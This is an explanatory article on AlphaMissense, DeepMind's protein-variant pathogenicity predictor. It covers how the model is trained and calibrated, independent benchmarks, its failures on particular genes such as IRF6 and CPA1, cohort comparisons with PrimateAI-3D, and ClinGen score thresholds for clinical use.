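# AlphaMissense: DeepMind's predictions of harmful protein variants and the decision to withhold the model's weights

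## How AlphaMissense scores a missense variant

AlphaMissense is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a missense variant, which makes a small change in a human protein, is to cause disease. Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in September 2023, along with scores for all 71 million possible human missense variants. Researchers and diagnostic laboratories consult such scores when they find an unclassified variant. DeepMind released the scores and the model's code but not its weights, the learned numbers the code needs to make useful predictions.

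### Missense variants and the shortage of classifications

Genes encode proteins in groups of three DNA letters called codons, and nearly every codon stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A missense variant is a single-letter change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. *Making sense of missense* (Molotkov, Mardis and Artomov, 2024) compares missense variants with two simpler cases. A synonymous variant changes the DNA but not the amino acid, and usually has no effect. A nonsense variant cuts the protein short and often disables it. The effect of a missense variant can fall anywhere between these, depending on whether the new amino acid disrupts the protein's folding, stability or chemical activity.

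Clinical geneticists weigh several lines of evidence to classify a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign (harmless). If the evidence supports neither, the variant is "of uncertain significance", and most missense variants are in this group. The average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, according to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023). By then, researchers had seen over 4 million different missense variants in humans, and experts had classified about 2% of those, some 80,000, or roughly 0.1% of the 71 million possible. Gerasimavicius, Teichmann and Marsh (2025), in *Leveraging protein structural information to improve variant effect prediction*, put the number seen at 9.15 million and the classified share of all possible variants still at about 0.1%, so sequencing has been finding variants faster than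 experts can classify them.

The main obstacle is that most variants are rare. *The landscape of tolerated genetic variation in humans and primates* (Gao, Hamp and colleagues, 2023) reports that 95% of the variants in gnomAD, a database of DNA sequences from 141,456 people, have a frequency below one in 10,000. Even the largest sequencing laboratories would seldom find a variant that rare in two unrelated patients, and a single patient provides only weak evidence.

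ClinVar and deep mutational scans provide direct evidence about variants. ClinVar is a public archive of variants with the clinical classifications that laboratories have submitted. A deep mutational scan is an experiment that measures the effects of thousands of variants of one protein. The scans cover far more variants per protein than ClinVar does, but they measure effects in the laboratory, not in patients, and few proteins have been scanned. ProteinGym, a standard collection described in *AlphaMissenseR* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has scans of 186 of the more than 19,000 human proteins.

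Variant effect predictors, programs that estimate from sequence, structure or population data how damaging a variant is, are meant to cover the rest. Dozens existed before 2023. Many learned directly from ClinVar-style classifications, and others avoided them. EVE works from the related sequences of a protein in other species, on the reasoning that an amino acid which evolution never tolerated at some position is probably harmful there. ESM-1v is a protein language model: its makers trained it on great numbers of protein sequences to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a text model fills in missing words. Such a model can score a variant by comparing the probability it assigns to the usual amino acid with the probability it assigns to the new one,

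$$\log p(\text{usual}) - \log p(\text{new}),$$

so that a large value marks a substitution that looks out of place. PrimateAI, which the sequencing company Illumina published in 2018, learned from the variants that humans and other primates carry. AlphaMissense combines all of these ideas with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence.

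### What the model keeps from AlphaFold

DeepMind's engineers built AlphaMissense by modifying a copy of AlphaFold's code, according to the project's description, which Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaMissense* reproduces. For each variant, the program takes the protein's sequence, the position of the change, the original amino acid and the new one. It searches large sequence databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences, one under another, in a multiple sequence alignment. If every relative has the same amino acid in a column, that suggests a change at that position does harm. Columns that vary together often correspond to positions that touch in the folded protein, and AlphaFold infers much of a protein's shape from such patterns.

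AlphaMissense keeps AlphaFold's Evoformer, a stack of neural-network layers. According to Gerasimavicius and colleagues, the first stage of training taught the network to predict structures, as AlphaFold does, and in parallel to recover masked amino acids, as a protein language model does. Both tasks ran through the Evoformer, so the layers that estimate which amino acid belongs at a position also carry information about what surrounds that position in space. The variant score comes from the masked-amino-acid task.

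According to Google DeepMind, AlphaMissense does not predict how a variant changes a protein's structure or affects its stability, although Molotkov and colleagues describe it roughly as working out how a variant deforms the protein. AlphaFold would be a poor tool for that anyway because, as Gerasimavicius and colleagues point out, the structures it produces for mutant proteins hardly differ from those of the normal ones. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president and co-author of the *Science* paper, spoke more loosely in Scientific American's *AI Tool Pinpoints Genetic Mutations That Cause Disease*, crediting the model with AlphaFold's "intuition" about where in a protein harmful changes are likely to fall.

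Gerasimavicius and colleagues looked at the few predictors, including AlphaMissense, whose developers had removed components one at a time and measured how much performance fell. Structure did not contribute very much to any of them. The connection to AlphaFold explains AlphaMissense's name and design more than its accuracy, which probably comes mostly from evolutionary information in the alignments.

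### Training on weak labels

After the first stage, the network can estimate which amino acids are plausible at a position, but an implausible amino acid need not cause disease. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses labelled examples to adjust the network to separate harmful variants from harmless ones. ClinVar, the obvious source of labels, covers genes unevenly. Gao and Farh (2021) noted in *Predicting the clinical impact of human mutation with deep neural networks* that about half of its variants came from 200 genes, roughly 1% of the total. Many expert classifications also rest on questionable evidence. Some patients have had a diagnosis reversed after the variant blamed for their disease turned out to be common in a population that geneticists had barely studied. A model trained on such labels can learn the biases of the people who made them.

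DeepMind instead used weak labels, which are inferred from indirect evidence. The method comes from PrimateAI. Natural selection tends to remove variants that seriously harm their carriers, so a variant that many people carry is almost certainly benign. Humans alone supply too few of these, because only about one in 1,000 possible missense variants has a frequency above 0.1%. Gao, Farh and their colleagues turned to other primates. Chimpanzees share 99.4% of our amino acid sequence, and a variant that is common in them is likely to be tolerable in us. Six primate species added more than 300,000 variants. The assumption has held up well. When Gao and colleagues extended the survey to 233 species, about 99% of the well-reviewed ClinVar variants that also occurred in another primate were benign, compared with 63% of well-reviewed ClinVar missense variants overall. They re-examined the 36 exceptions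 and found that eight had too little evidence for the pathogenic label, nine were mild, and 19 do appear to cause disease in humans but not in the primates that carry them.

There is no equally good source of pathogenic examples. PrimateAI's developers paired each benign variant with an unlabelled one and trained the network to tell the two groups apart. AlphaMissense does the same, using variants absent from human and primate databases in place of pathogenic ones. However, a variant may be absent for reasons unrelated to harm. Some DNA letters mutate more readily than others, depending on their neighbours, and without a correction the network could score well just by learning which mutations are frequent. DeepMind therefore drew as many unseen variants as seen ones for each three-letter DNA context. According to NAIC's Norwegian course notes, *Model training and validation*, it also matched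 the draw to how often each protein appears among the benign examples, so that the network could not simply learn to mark every variant in a vital protein as harmful.

The resulting labels are noisy on both sides. On the benign side, AlphaMissense relies mostly on human variants, whereas PrimateAI-3D, the 2023 successor to PrimateAI, relies mostly on primate ones. Parry, Bosc and colleagues, all Illumina employees, call this a notable difference in *PrimateAI-3D outperforms AlphaMissense in real-world cohorts*. Many human variants are recent, and selection has not had time to remove the harmful ones. Only 80% of the well-reviewed ClinVar variants that also occur in gnomAD are benign. To compensate, DeepMind weighted the examples by frequency, so that a rare variant counts for less in training than a common one.

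The pathogenic labels are less reliable than the benign ones, because many unseen variants are harmless changes that no sequenced person happens to carry. DeepMind scored the unseen variants with a first version of AlphaMissense, dropped those that looked benign, and continued training on the rest. This should remove much of the noise, though any systematic mistake in the first version could pass into the next.

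*Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (Cheng, Novati and colleagues, 2023) states that the model reached its results without explicitly training on the clinical and experimental benchmarks. That is true of the fine-tuning labels, but ClinVar variants were used later. They formed part of the validation data, the held-out examples that guide decisions about a model during its development (NAIC, *Data Preparation*). They were also used to set the scale of the scores.

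### From a DNA letter to a score

Google DeepMind illustrates the process with a change of the codon CAG to CGG, which changes the amino acid from glutamine (Q in the one-letter code) to arginine (R). The program receives the protein's sequence, the position, Q and R, and builds the alignment. The network then processes the alignment and returns one raw number for the change. The released code stores this number under a name that means "difference of logits". A logit is a probability on a logarithmic scale, so the name fits the way protein language models compare the usual amino acid with the new one.

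The raw number has no natural unit. DeepMind converts it with a logistic regression, which squeezes any number $x$ into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a fit to ClinVar variants. The conversion changes the variants' scores but not their ranking. DeepMind's illustration gives no score for its example, a swap of glutamine for arginine. No single score would apply to every such swap, because it may be harmless at one position and damaging at another.

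A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten variants with that score are likely to be pathogenic, according to *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that worked with DeepMind on distributing the predictions. This holds for a mixture of variants like the one in ClinVar, where more than a third of the well-reviewed missense variants are pathogenic. The proportion is far lower among the 9,000 missense variants that an ordinary healthy person carries, so a randomly chosen variant with a score of 0.8 from that person's genome is less likely to cause disease.

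Two cut-offs divide the scale into three classes. The likely benign and likely pathogenic counts come from NAIC's *AlphaMissense community resource*, and the ambiguous count is the remainder, rounded.

| Class | Score | Share of possible missense variants | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely benign | below 0.34 | 57% | 40.9 million |
| Ambiguous | 0.34 to 0.564 | 11% | 7 to 8 million |
| Likely pathogenic | above 0.564 | 32% | 22.8 million |

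DeepMind chose the cut-offs to give 90% precision on ClinVar, meaning that 90% of the ClinVar variants the model classes as likely pathogenic are pathogenic, and 90% of those it classes as likely benign are benign. A variant that scores 0.57 is just inside the likely pathogenic class, but on the model's own scale its chance of being pathogenic is only a little better than even. The class still reaches 90% overall because many of its members score much higher. The label alone doesn't show this difference. Molotkov and colleagues add that DeepMind set the threshold on ClinVar as a whole, so it isn't guaranteed to work equally well in every gene.

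The class sizes also suggest how rough the initial weak labels were. If about 41 million possible variants are benign, and researchers have seen at most 9 million missense variants in humans, then some 32 million unseen variants are benign, about half of the unseen total. The starting rule would have treated every unseen variant as pathogenic.

### The published catalogue

The 71 million variants are changes to DNA. DeepMind also published scores for 216 million amino acid substitutions. The codon CAG, which encodes glutamine, illustrates the difference. Each of its three letters can change to three others, which makes nine possible single-letter variants. One of the nine still encodes glutamine and one is a stop signal. The remaining seven are missense variants, and since two of them produce histidine, they lead to six new amino acids. Replacing glutamine with any of the other 13 requires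 changing two or three letters of the codon. The larger file covers all 19 alternatives at every position of more than 19,000 proteins. A patient's single-letter missense variant will be in the smaller file, while the larger one is more useful to laboratory scientists, who can put any amino acid at a position.

Both files use one standard version of each protein, but cells can make several versions from the same gene. DeepMind also supplied predictions for about 60,000 alternative transcripts, but warned that it had not thoroughly evaluated these predictions.

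Another file gives each gene's mean score across all its possible missense variants. A high mean indicates a gene that tolerates little change. Geneticists already looked for such genes by comparing the number of variants people carry in a gene with the number expected from mutation alone. A marked shortage suggests that selection has been removing variants. In a short gene, though, the expected number is small, so a shortage is hard to distinguish from chance. The mean score does not rely on such a count, and Cheng and colleagues report that it helps predict which genes a cell cannot live without, including short ones that the counting methods lack the statistical power to detect.

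## Accuracy on known variants and in laboratory assays

Researchers test variant effect predictors against clinical classifications, mostly from ClinVar, and against measurements from deep mutational scans. AlphaMissense ranks near the top on both, but its accuracy varies widely from one protein to another.

### ClinVar and the problem of circularity

The usual measure is auROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random pathogenic variant above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 18,924 ClinVar variants, AlphaMissense reached 0.940, compared with 0.911 for EVE, which also learns without clinical labels. AlphaMissense therefore put about 6 in 100 pairs in the wrong order, and EVE about 9.

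A predictor can do well on such a test just by scoring whole genes high or low. If nearly all the ClinVar variants in one gene are pathogenic and nearly all those in another are benign, a program that scores every variant in the first gene higher than every variant in the second will order most pairs correctly, even if it can't tell apart variants of the same gene. DeepMind therefore also calculated the auROC separately within each of 612 genes. AlphaMissense averaged 0.950 and EVE 0.921, so the lead over EVE doesn't come from differences between genes. Parry and colleagues, who developed the competing predictor PrimateAI-3D, got almost the same within-gene figure for AlphaMissense, 0.951, and 0.940 for their own program.

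ClinVar results can still mislead because of circularity, the inflation that arises when a predictor's training or tuning data overlap with its test data. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) describes two forms. In variant-level circularity, the test variants themselves were in the training or tuning data. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from genes in those data, and the predictor has learned which genes tend to carry pathogenic variants. Using population frequencies in training can also inflate results. Clinical laboratories may call a variant benign solely because its frequency exceeds 5%, so a predictor trained on frequencies has in effect been trained on the labels of many benign ClinVar variants.

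The inflation can be large. *AnnotateMissense* (Muneeb and Ascher, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 303 features of each variant, including population frequencies and the scores of older predictors. On 132,714 ClinVar variants, it reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.94, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the features that came from tools trained on clinical databases, the best result was 0.73. The removed features also carry real information, so the drop alone doesn't prove circularity. However, the full classifier scored only 0.76 on variants from a newer ClinVar release, which suggests that overlap produced much of the original 0.94.

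AlphaMissense should be less affected by this, since its training labels did not come from ClinVar, but some of its validation data did. According to Parry and colleagues, the AlphaMissense paper states that DeepMind used ClinVar variants to choose between versions of the model and to set its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. DeepMind also used evaluation data, including deep mutational scans from ProteinGym, to choose which point in training to take the final model from. These choices give the model far less information than training on thousands of labels would, but they favour whichever version happens to suit the benchmarks. Google DeepMind's statement that it did not explicitly train the model on the benchmarks is accurate but leaves out this tuning.

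One remedy is to test predictors on variants that laboratories classified recently. Rastogi, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did so in a challenge run by the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, a community project that tests variant predictors. As Livesey and Marsh describe it, the challenge covered 60 predictors and 10,456 variants that had entered the databases after a cut-off date. It accepted predictions submitted before that date, as well as methods that had never trained on clinical variants. A smaller test used 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene so that predictors could not gain an advantage by recognising the gene. Among predictors that do not use population frequency directly, the top three in that test were AlphaMissense, ESM-1v and EVE.

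All these tests use variants that experts could classify, and those are probably the easier ones. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification for variants of uncertain significance* compares the model's predictions with the classifications of 5,845 variants in the Mastermind database. The predictions matched for 1,352 of the 1,576 pathogenic variants (86%) but only 132 of the 184 benign ones (72%). The other 4,085 were variants of uncertain significance, and the published totals imply that the model classified about 60% of them as likely pathogenic. Nobody yet knows how many of those predictions are right, but the weaker agreement on benign variants is a reason to suspect that some are wrong.

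### Deep mutational scans

Unlike ClinVar, deep mutational scans do not depend on past clinical judgement. To compare a predictor with a scan, researchers usually rank the variants by predicted harm and by measured harm, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

*AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact than earlier prediction algorithms* (Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues, 2023) was the first independent check of AlphaMissense, published five weeks after the model came out. It compared AlphaMissense with 38 other predictors on 17,696 variants of five genes. The assays differed a great deal between genes. For BRCA1, a DNA-repair gene linked to breast cancer, experimenters had measured whether human cells survived with each variant. For KCNQ4, a gene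 linked to deafness, they had measured electrical currents through the channel it encodes.

| Gene | AlphaMissense's correlation | Its rank of 39 | Best other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 0.580 | 1 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.571 |
| PTEN | 0.466 | 1 | DEOGEN2, 0.450 |
| MSH2 | 0.348 | 2 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.352 |
| DDX3X | 0.208 | 3 | MutationAssessor, 0.227 |
| KCNQ4 | 0.394 | 5 | PrimateAI-3D, 0.432 |

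AlphaMissense was the only predictor in the top five for every gene. Ljungdahl and colleagues called it the best in its class but described the improvement as modest. In the table, it led by less than 0.02 where it came first. Accuracy varied far more between genes than between the leading predictors. Low AlphaMissense scores were mostly reliable, but many variants with high scores worked normally in the assays. ClinVar's classifications of these variants generally agreed with the assays, so AlphaMissense seems to call too many variants pathogenic. REVEL, an older predictor that clinical laboratories use widely, had the same problem.

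Livesey and Marsh ran a much larger comparison, of 97 predictors on scans of 36 human proteins, and left out every variant that appears in ClinVar or gnomAD. Not every predictor scores every variant, and one that skips a difficult region of a protein can look better than it is. Livesey and Marsh therefore compared predictors in pairs, using only the variants that both had scored. The predictor whose scores correlated better with the scan results won the pairing, and each predictor was rated by its average win rate against all the others.

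CPT-1 came first with 92.8% and AlphaMissense second with 90.7%. To see how much the order depended on the choice of proteins, Livesey and Marsh repeated the ranking 1,000 times with random draws from the 36. The gap between the top two could be due to chance ($p = 0.169$), as could AlphaMissense's lead over ESCOTT ($p = 0.094$) and popEVE ($p = 0.108$), which came third and fourth. AlphaMissense beat CPT-1 when the two were compared directly, but CPT-1 ranked higher overall because it won more consistently against the other leading programs. CPT-1 combines the scores of EVE and ESM-1v with features from AlphaFold structures. Its developers trained it on five scans, which Livesey and Marsh excluded when they scored it.

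When AlphaMissense appeared, Marsh expected other predictors to overtake it soon, but in his April 2025 ranking only CPT-1 was ahead. CPT-1 dates from the same year as AlphaMissense, and the difference between them could be chance. AlphaMissense had no clear lead either. ESCOTT does about as well without using any human variant data, and its close relative GEMME, which ranked sixth, runs without the specialised processors that most large models need. In a narrower test in 2026, Muneeb and Ascher found that removing AlphaMissense and a family of protein language models from their classifier's 303 features barely changed its result (0.9409 against 0.9411). The other features evidently carried much the same information, though some came from tools with the circularity problem.

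The top three programs in the 2025 ranking all use protein structure in some form. Livesey and Marsh had found no advantage for such programs in earlier comparisons, and they suggest that structure may matter more now that predicted structures exist for all human proteins. The component-removal tests are some evidence against this, since structure contributed little in them. The top three also use evolutionary information well, so the ranking can't show which kind of information explains their success.

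Even the best predictors agree only loosely with the assays. The highest correlation any predictor achieved for each protein averaged 0.58 and ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8. Part of the shortfall comes from the proteins and the assays. If a small protein tolerates almost no change anywhere, its variants differ little in their effects, so the correlation will be low even for a good predictor.

### Do assay results carry over to the clinic?

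An assay may measure something that has little to do with a disease. To check whether this undermines their ranking, Livesey and Marsh also tested how well the predictors separate pathogenic ClinVar variants from gnomAD variants, most of them rare, in 819 proteins. They prefer gnomAD variants to ClinVar's benign ones because the hard task in a clinic is telling a rare harmless variant from a rare harmful one, and frequency helps little with that. A few of the gnomAD variants are probably pathogenic but not yet classified.

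Win rates in the two contests had a correlation of 0.978 for the predictors that use no human variant data and 0.839 for those trained on clinical labels. Most of the clinically trained predictors did better in the clinical contest than their assay results would suggest. SNPred and MetaRNN, for example, came 13th and 18th on the assays but first and second on the clinical variants. Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this to circularity, since they had not removed the variants on which these programs were trained. They doubt that the programs learned something about disease that assays miss, partly because VARITY, whose developers used clinical labels but took great care to avoid circularity, shows no such gain.

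This comparison also roughly measures how much AlphaMissense benefits from its exposure to human data. Molotkov and colleagues report that it ranked third in the clinical comparison. Its clinical result was slightly better than its assay result would predict, but it stayed close to the line set by the predictors that use no human variants, so any inflation from human data seems small. There is also no sign that using assay data to help choose the model gave it a large advantage on the scans, which would have moved it off the line in the other direction. ESM-1v, which its makers chose from several candidates for its agreement with scans, shows a slight shift in that direction.

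Molotkov and colleagues object that Livesey and Marsh never checked the individual assays against clinical labels, and that assays often disagree with what doctors see in patients. This is a good reason not to diagnose anyone from a single assay, but a weaker objection to the ranking, which averages over 36 proteins and agrees with the clinical contest. The ranking shows that AlphaMissense is better than most alternatives, but its score for a variant in a particular gene could still be wrong.

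### Differences between proteins

AlphaMissense does reasonably well on most broad protein groups. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* compares its predictions with ClinVar and finds a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.6 in nearly every group, including some where the researchers had expected worse results. One exception was a set of short segments of membrane proteins that take on a fixed shape only when they bind a partner. ClinVar has few classified variants for these segments, so the low score may be due more to limited data than to the model.

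The other exception was CFTR, the protein that is faulty in cystic fibrosis, on which researchers disagree. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense pathogenicity predictions against cystic fibrosis variants* (McDonald, Oliver and colleagues, 2024) found adequate results for severe variants but many false alarms among common ones. The protein-group analysis attributes the poor result to the quality of ClinVar's CFTR entries and reports good results against CFTR2, a specialist database of cystic fibrosis variants. However, that comparison left out variants with unknown consequences and those that AlphaMissense scored as ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous scores removes the cases on which the model is least certain, which makes it look better than it would to a laboratory that has to deal with every variant it finds.

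The benchmarks may have a more general bias. Parry and colleagues found that the genes in ClinVar tests and deep mutational scans have changed less during evolution than the average human gene. AlphaMissense relies heavily on evolutionary patterns, so it may do worse on the many proteins where those patterns are weaker.

The worst published result for a single protein is for IRF6, which helps to form the face and is linked to cleft lip and palate. Murali, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure*, compared AlphaMissense's predictions with an earlier experiment on zebrafish embryos that lacked the fish version of the gene. The experimenters had injected each embryo with genetic instructions for one human variant and watched whether it developed normally or ruptured. Of the 37 variants, 18 rescued the embryos and 19 did not. AlphaMissense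 classified all 19 that failed as pathogenic, but also 15 of the 18 that rescued the embryos.

AlphaMissense's result looks very poor, but the other predictors did no better. All 21 programs that sort variants into classes labelled the same 19 of the 37 variants harmful. Of the five predictors that Murali and colleagues examined closely, the best matched the fish results on 20 variants, while AlphaMissense matched them on 22. The fish experiment is also an imperfect standard. ClinVar has definite classifications for 11 of the variants, and five of these conflict with the experiment because ClinVar lists the variants as harmful but they rescued the embryos. AlphaMissense's predictions matched ClinVar on four of those five. An injected embryo may also make more of the protein than it normally would, which could hide a partial defect. Some of AlphaMissense's 15 apparent errors may therefore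 be correct predictions.

AlphaMissense fails more clearly on CPA1, a gene that encodes a digestive enzyme made in the pancreas, because the gene's biology is better understood. Some variants of CPA1 cause pancreatitis, but loss of the enzyme's activity does not, and people who carry variants that disable it are typically healthy. Zheng, Scheers and Sándor (2026), in a letter to *Gut*, trace the harm to variants that make the protein misfold, which stresses the cells that produce it. Molotkov and colleagues recount that AlphaMissense often scored variants as pathogenic because they reduced the enzyme's activity or made it easier for other enzymes to cut up, neither of which leads to the disease. The model was probably right that these variants damage the protein. Evolution has preserved the enzyme's active parts because animals need to digest food, but people seem to manage with one working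 copy of the gene.

The acetylcholine receptor is the channel through which nerves signal to muscles. Faults in its genes cause congenital myasthenic syndromes, a group of inherited muscle weaknesses. Ryan-Phillips, Henehan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity*, examined 61 variants of the receptor that a British referral service had tested in the laboratory. AlphaMissense classified 39 correctly, called 8 ambiguous and got 14 wrong. Nine of its errors were among the 19 harmless variants. EVE got only 17 right. AlamutVP, a program that many clinical geneticists use, also got 17 right, but its cut-offs were more cautious than AlphaMissense's, and it called 43 ambiguous and got only one wrong. It also ranked the variants better than AlphaMissense, with an auROC of 0.77 against 0.72.

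An auROC of 0.72 is far below the average of 0.95 within ClinVar genes. The way the variants were selected may explain part of the gap, because they came from patients with suspected myasthenia and even the harmless ones had looked suspicious enough to test. The harmful variants also cause different faults, with some reducing the number of receptors, some keeping the channel open too long and others closing it too soon. A treatment that helps patients with one type of fault can harm those with another, so a doctor needs to know the type, which a single pathogenicity score cannot show.

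The same limitation appears in work on PTEN, a gene in which some variants cause tumour syndromes and others are associated with autism. In *Image-based, pooled phenotyping reveals multidimensional, disease-specific variant effects*, Pendyala, Partington and colleagues (2025) photographed millions of cells carrying different variants and measured how each variant changed the protein's amount, activity and location. Scores from AlphaMissense, EVE and REVEL correlated fairly well with the protein's activity (0.56 to 0.72) but only weakly with its location (0.09 to 0.32, ignoring sign). Location matters because many of the autism-associated variants shift the protein into the nucleus. AlphaMissense separated pathogenic PTEN variants from those in the general population about as well as the images did. It did worse at telling apart population variants, tumour-syndrome variants and autism variants,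 with an averaged auROC of 0.76, against 0.92 for the cell measurements.

When disease does follow from loss of a protein's function, AlphaMissense can be very accurate. CNGA1 encodes part of a channel that the eye's rod cells need to detect light, and people who inherit two faulty copies develop retinitis pigmentosa and gradually lose their sight. In *Systematic functional evaluation of CNGA1 missense variants associated with retinitis pigmentosa*, Reuter, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) tested 86 variants in cells that glow when calcium flows through the channel. AlphaMissense classified 86.1% correctly, compared with 87.3% for CPT-1 and 74.7% for REVEL. These percentages are consistent with a set of 79 variants, in which case AlphaMissense and CPT-1 differ by a single variant. CPT-1 also had an advantage, because it had no published cut-off and Reuter and colleagues fitted one to these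 same variants. AlphaMissense's scores correlated slightly better with the assay than CPT-1's did (0.68 against 0.64).

Even this success calls for some caution, because CNGA1 itself gave no signal in the cells and Reuter and colleagues had to build the variants into a closely related channel. Also, 62 of the 82 variants with a clear result were faulty, so calling every variant harmful would have been right about three times in four.

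In all these genes, AlphaMissense predicts damage to a protein better than it predicts disease. Damage and disease nearly coincide for CNGA1. They match less closely when one working copy of a gene is enough, when the damaged function is not the one that matters for disease, or when a variant causes harm by giving the protein a new or excessive activity.

The samples are too small to give reliable error rates. If the 18 working IRF6 variants were a random sample, 15 false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 94%. For the acetylcholine receptor, 9 out of 19 gives a range of about 27% to 68%. The samples are also not random, because researchers chose variants that had appeared in patients or that they had particular reasons to test. Researchers may also be more likely to publish results on a gene when a popular program fails on it. These studies therefore cannot establish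 how often AlphaMissense fails across the genome, but they do show that its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a gene whose disease mechanism is unusual or unknown.

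## Results in patient data and use in diagnosis

Doctors want to know whether people who carry a variant become ill. Cohorts, large groups of people for whom researchers have both DNA sequences and health data, provide more direct evidence of this than expert classifications or laboratory assays. AlphaMissense also performs well in cohorts, but it does not outperform PrimateAI-3D, which it narrowly beat on ClinVar.

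### Cohort comparisons

Parry and colleagues compared the two programs in four cohorts and found that PrimateAI-3D performed better in all of them. Three cohorts consisted of patients with developmental disorders, autism or congenital heart disease, and there they tested the programs on de novo mutations, which a child carries but neither parent does. The 18,066 patients with developmental disorders had 27,030 such mutations, and the 2,997 healthy controls had 4,389. If a predictor works, the patients' missense mutations should tend to score higher than those of the controls.

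The fourth cohort was the UK Biobank, with data from 454,712 people. Parry and colleagues chose 76 pairs of a gene and a measurable trait that rare variants in the gene are known to shift, and checked whether carriers of higher-scoring variants had larger shifts. They also compared scores with the blood levels of 701 proteins in 41,836 participants, since harmful variants often reduce the amount of a protein. PrimateAI-3D came first again, with AlphaMissense close behind.

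These researchers developed PrimateAI-3D and had already used most of the same benchmarks to show that it outperformed 16 older programs. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, had their own predictor but no stake in AlphaMissense or PrimateAI-3D. They tested how well the programs distinguished 2,536 de novo mutations in patients with neurodevelopmental disorders from 348 in controls. AlphaMissense and PrimateAI-3D both had an auROC of about 0.65, so PrimateAI-3D's lead did not reappear. AlphaMissense had the highest auROC of all the programs, 0.90, in distinguishing 878 mutations that recur in tumours from 1,756 rare variants in the general population.

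An auROC of 0.65 looks poor beside the 0.95 that AlphaMissense reaches within ClinVar genes, but the test treats every patient's mutation as harmful, and many are there by coincidence. Suppose that only a third of the patients' mutations cause disease and the rest resemble those of the controls. A predictor that scores 0.95 on the harmful third can then do no better than guess on the others, and its overall result is

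$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.95+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5=0.65.$$

The true share is unknown, but the example shows that a low figure in such a cohort is compatible with a good predictor.

Such noise lowers every program's result, so it doesn't explain why the order changes between tests. Parry and colleagues suspect that AlphaMissense did better on ClinVar and the assays because DeepMind had used such data to tune it. The tests also measure different abilities. Their ClinVar test ranks variants within one gene at a time, whereas the de novo test pools mutations from all genes, so a program can do better in the de novo test by giving high scores to variants in genes where damage causes childhood disease. The UK Biobank test measures gradual shifts in a trait rather than the presence of a severe disorder.

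The two programs' training data also differ, but this isn't simply a disadvantage for AlphaMissense. Parry and colleagues trained a version of PrimateAI-3D on human variants alone and averaged its rankings with the original's, which improved performance on all seven benchmarks. Human and primate variants evidently provide partly different information.

### What a score is worth to a laboratory

Most diagnostic laboratories classify variants using the ACMG/AMP guidelines, which two American professional bodies published in 2015, and an AlphaMissense score can be only one part of the evidence. Other evidence includes how common the variant is, whether it accompanies the disease in families, and experimental results. Laboratories rate each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, then follow the guidelines' rules for combining the pieces to place the variant in one of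 five classes, from benign to pathogenic. Computational evidence has the code PP3 when it suggests that the variant causes disease and BP4 when it suggests that it does not.

The 2015 rules counted PP3 and BP4 only as supporting evidence, the weakest level, and only when several programs agreed. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, pointed out that many programs overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The rules also set no score thresholds, and laboratories applied them differently. ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for interpreting variants, now advises laboratories to use one calibrated program and to choose it before seeing its prediction, because a laboratory that tried several could pick whichever gave the answer it expected. A high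 enough score can count as strong evidence for pathogenicity, and a low enough one as moderate evidence for benignity.

The calibration rests on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score $s$ is among pathogenic variants than among benign ones:

$$\text{LR}(s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{pathogenic})}{p(s\mid\text{benign})}$$

Multiplying the odds that a variant is pathogenic by this ratio gives the new odds once the score is known. Pejaver and colleagues estimated the ratio at each score from at least 100 ClinVar variants with similar scores and, to be cautious, used the lower end of the margin of error. A score counted as supporting evidence if the ratio was at least 2.4 at that score and all higher ones. Moderate evidence likewise required a ratio of at least 5.8, and strong evidence 33.5.

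In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied this method to AlphaMissense. They expressed the results in points, a system they expected the next edition of the guidelines to adopt.

| AlphaMissense score | DeepMind's class | Clinical evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 or below | likely benign | more than moderate, for benign | −3 |
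| 0.071 to 0.099 | likely benign | moderate, for benign | −2 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | likely benign | supporting, for benign | −1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | any of the three | none | 0 |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | likely pathogenic | supporting, for pathogenic | +1 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | likely pathogenic | moderate, for pathogenic | +2 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | likely pathogenic | more than moderate, for pathogenic | +3 |
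| 0.990 or above | likely pathogenic | strong, for pathogenic | +4 |

The 2015 rules have no level between moderate and strong, so for now a laboratory that follows them would count three points as moderate.

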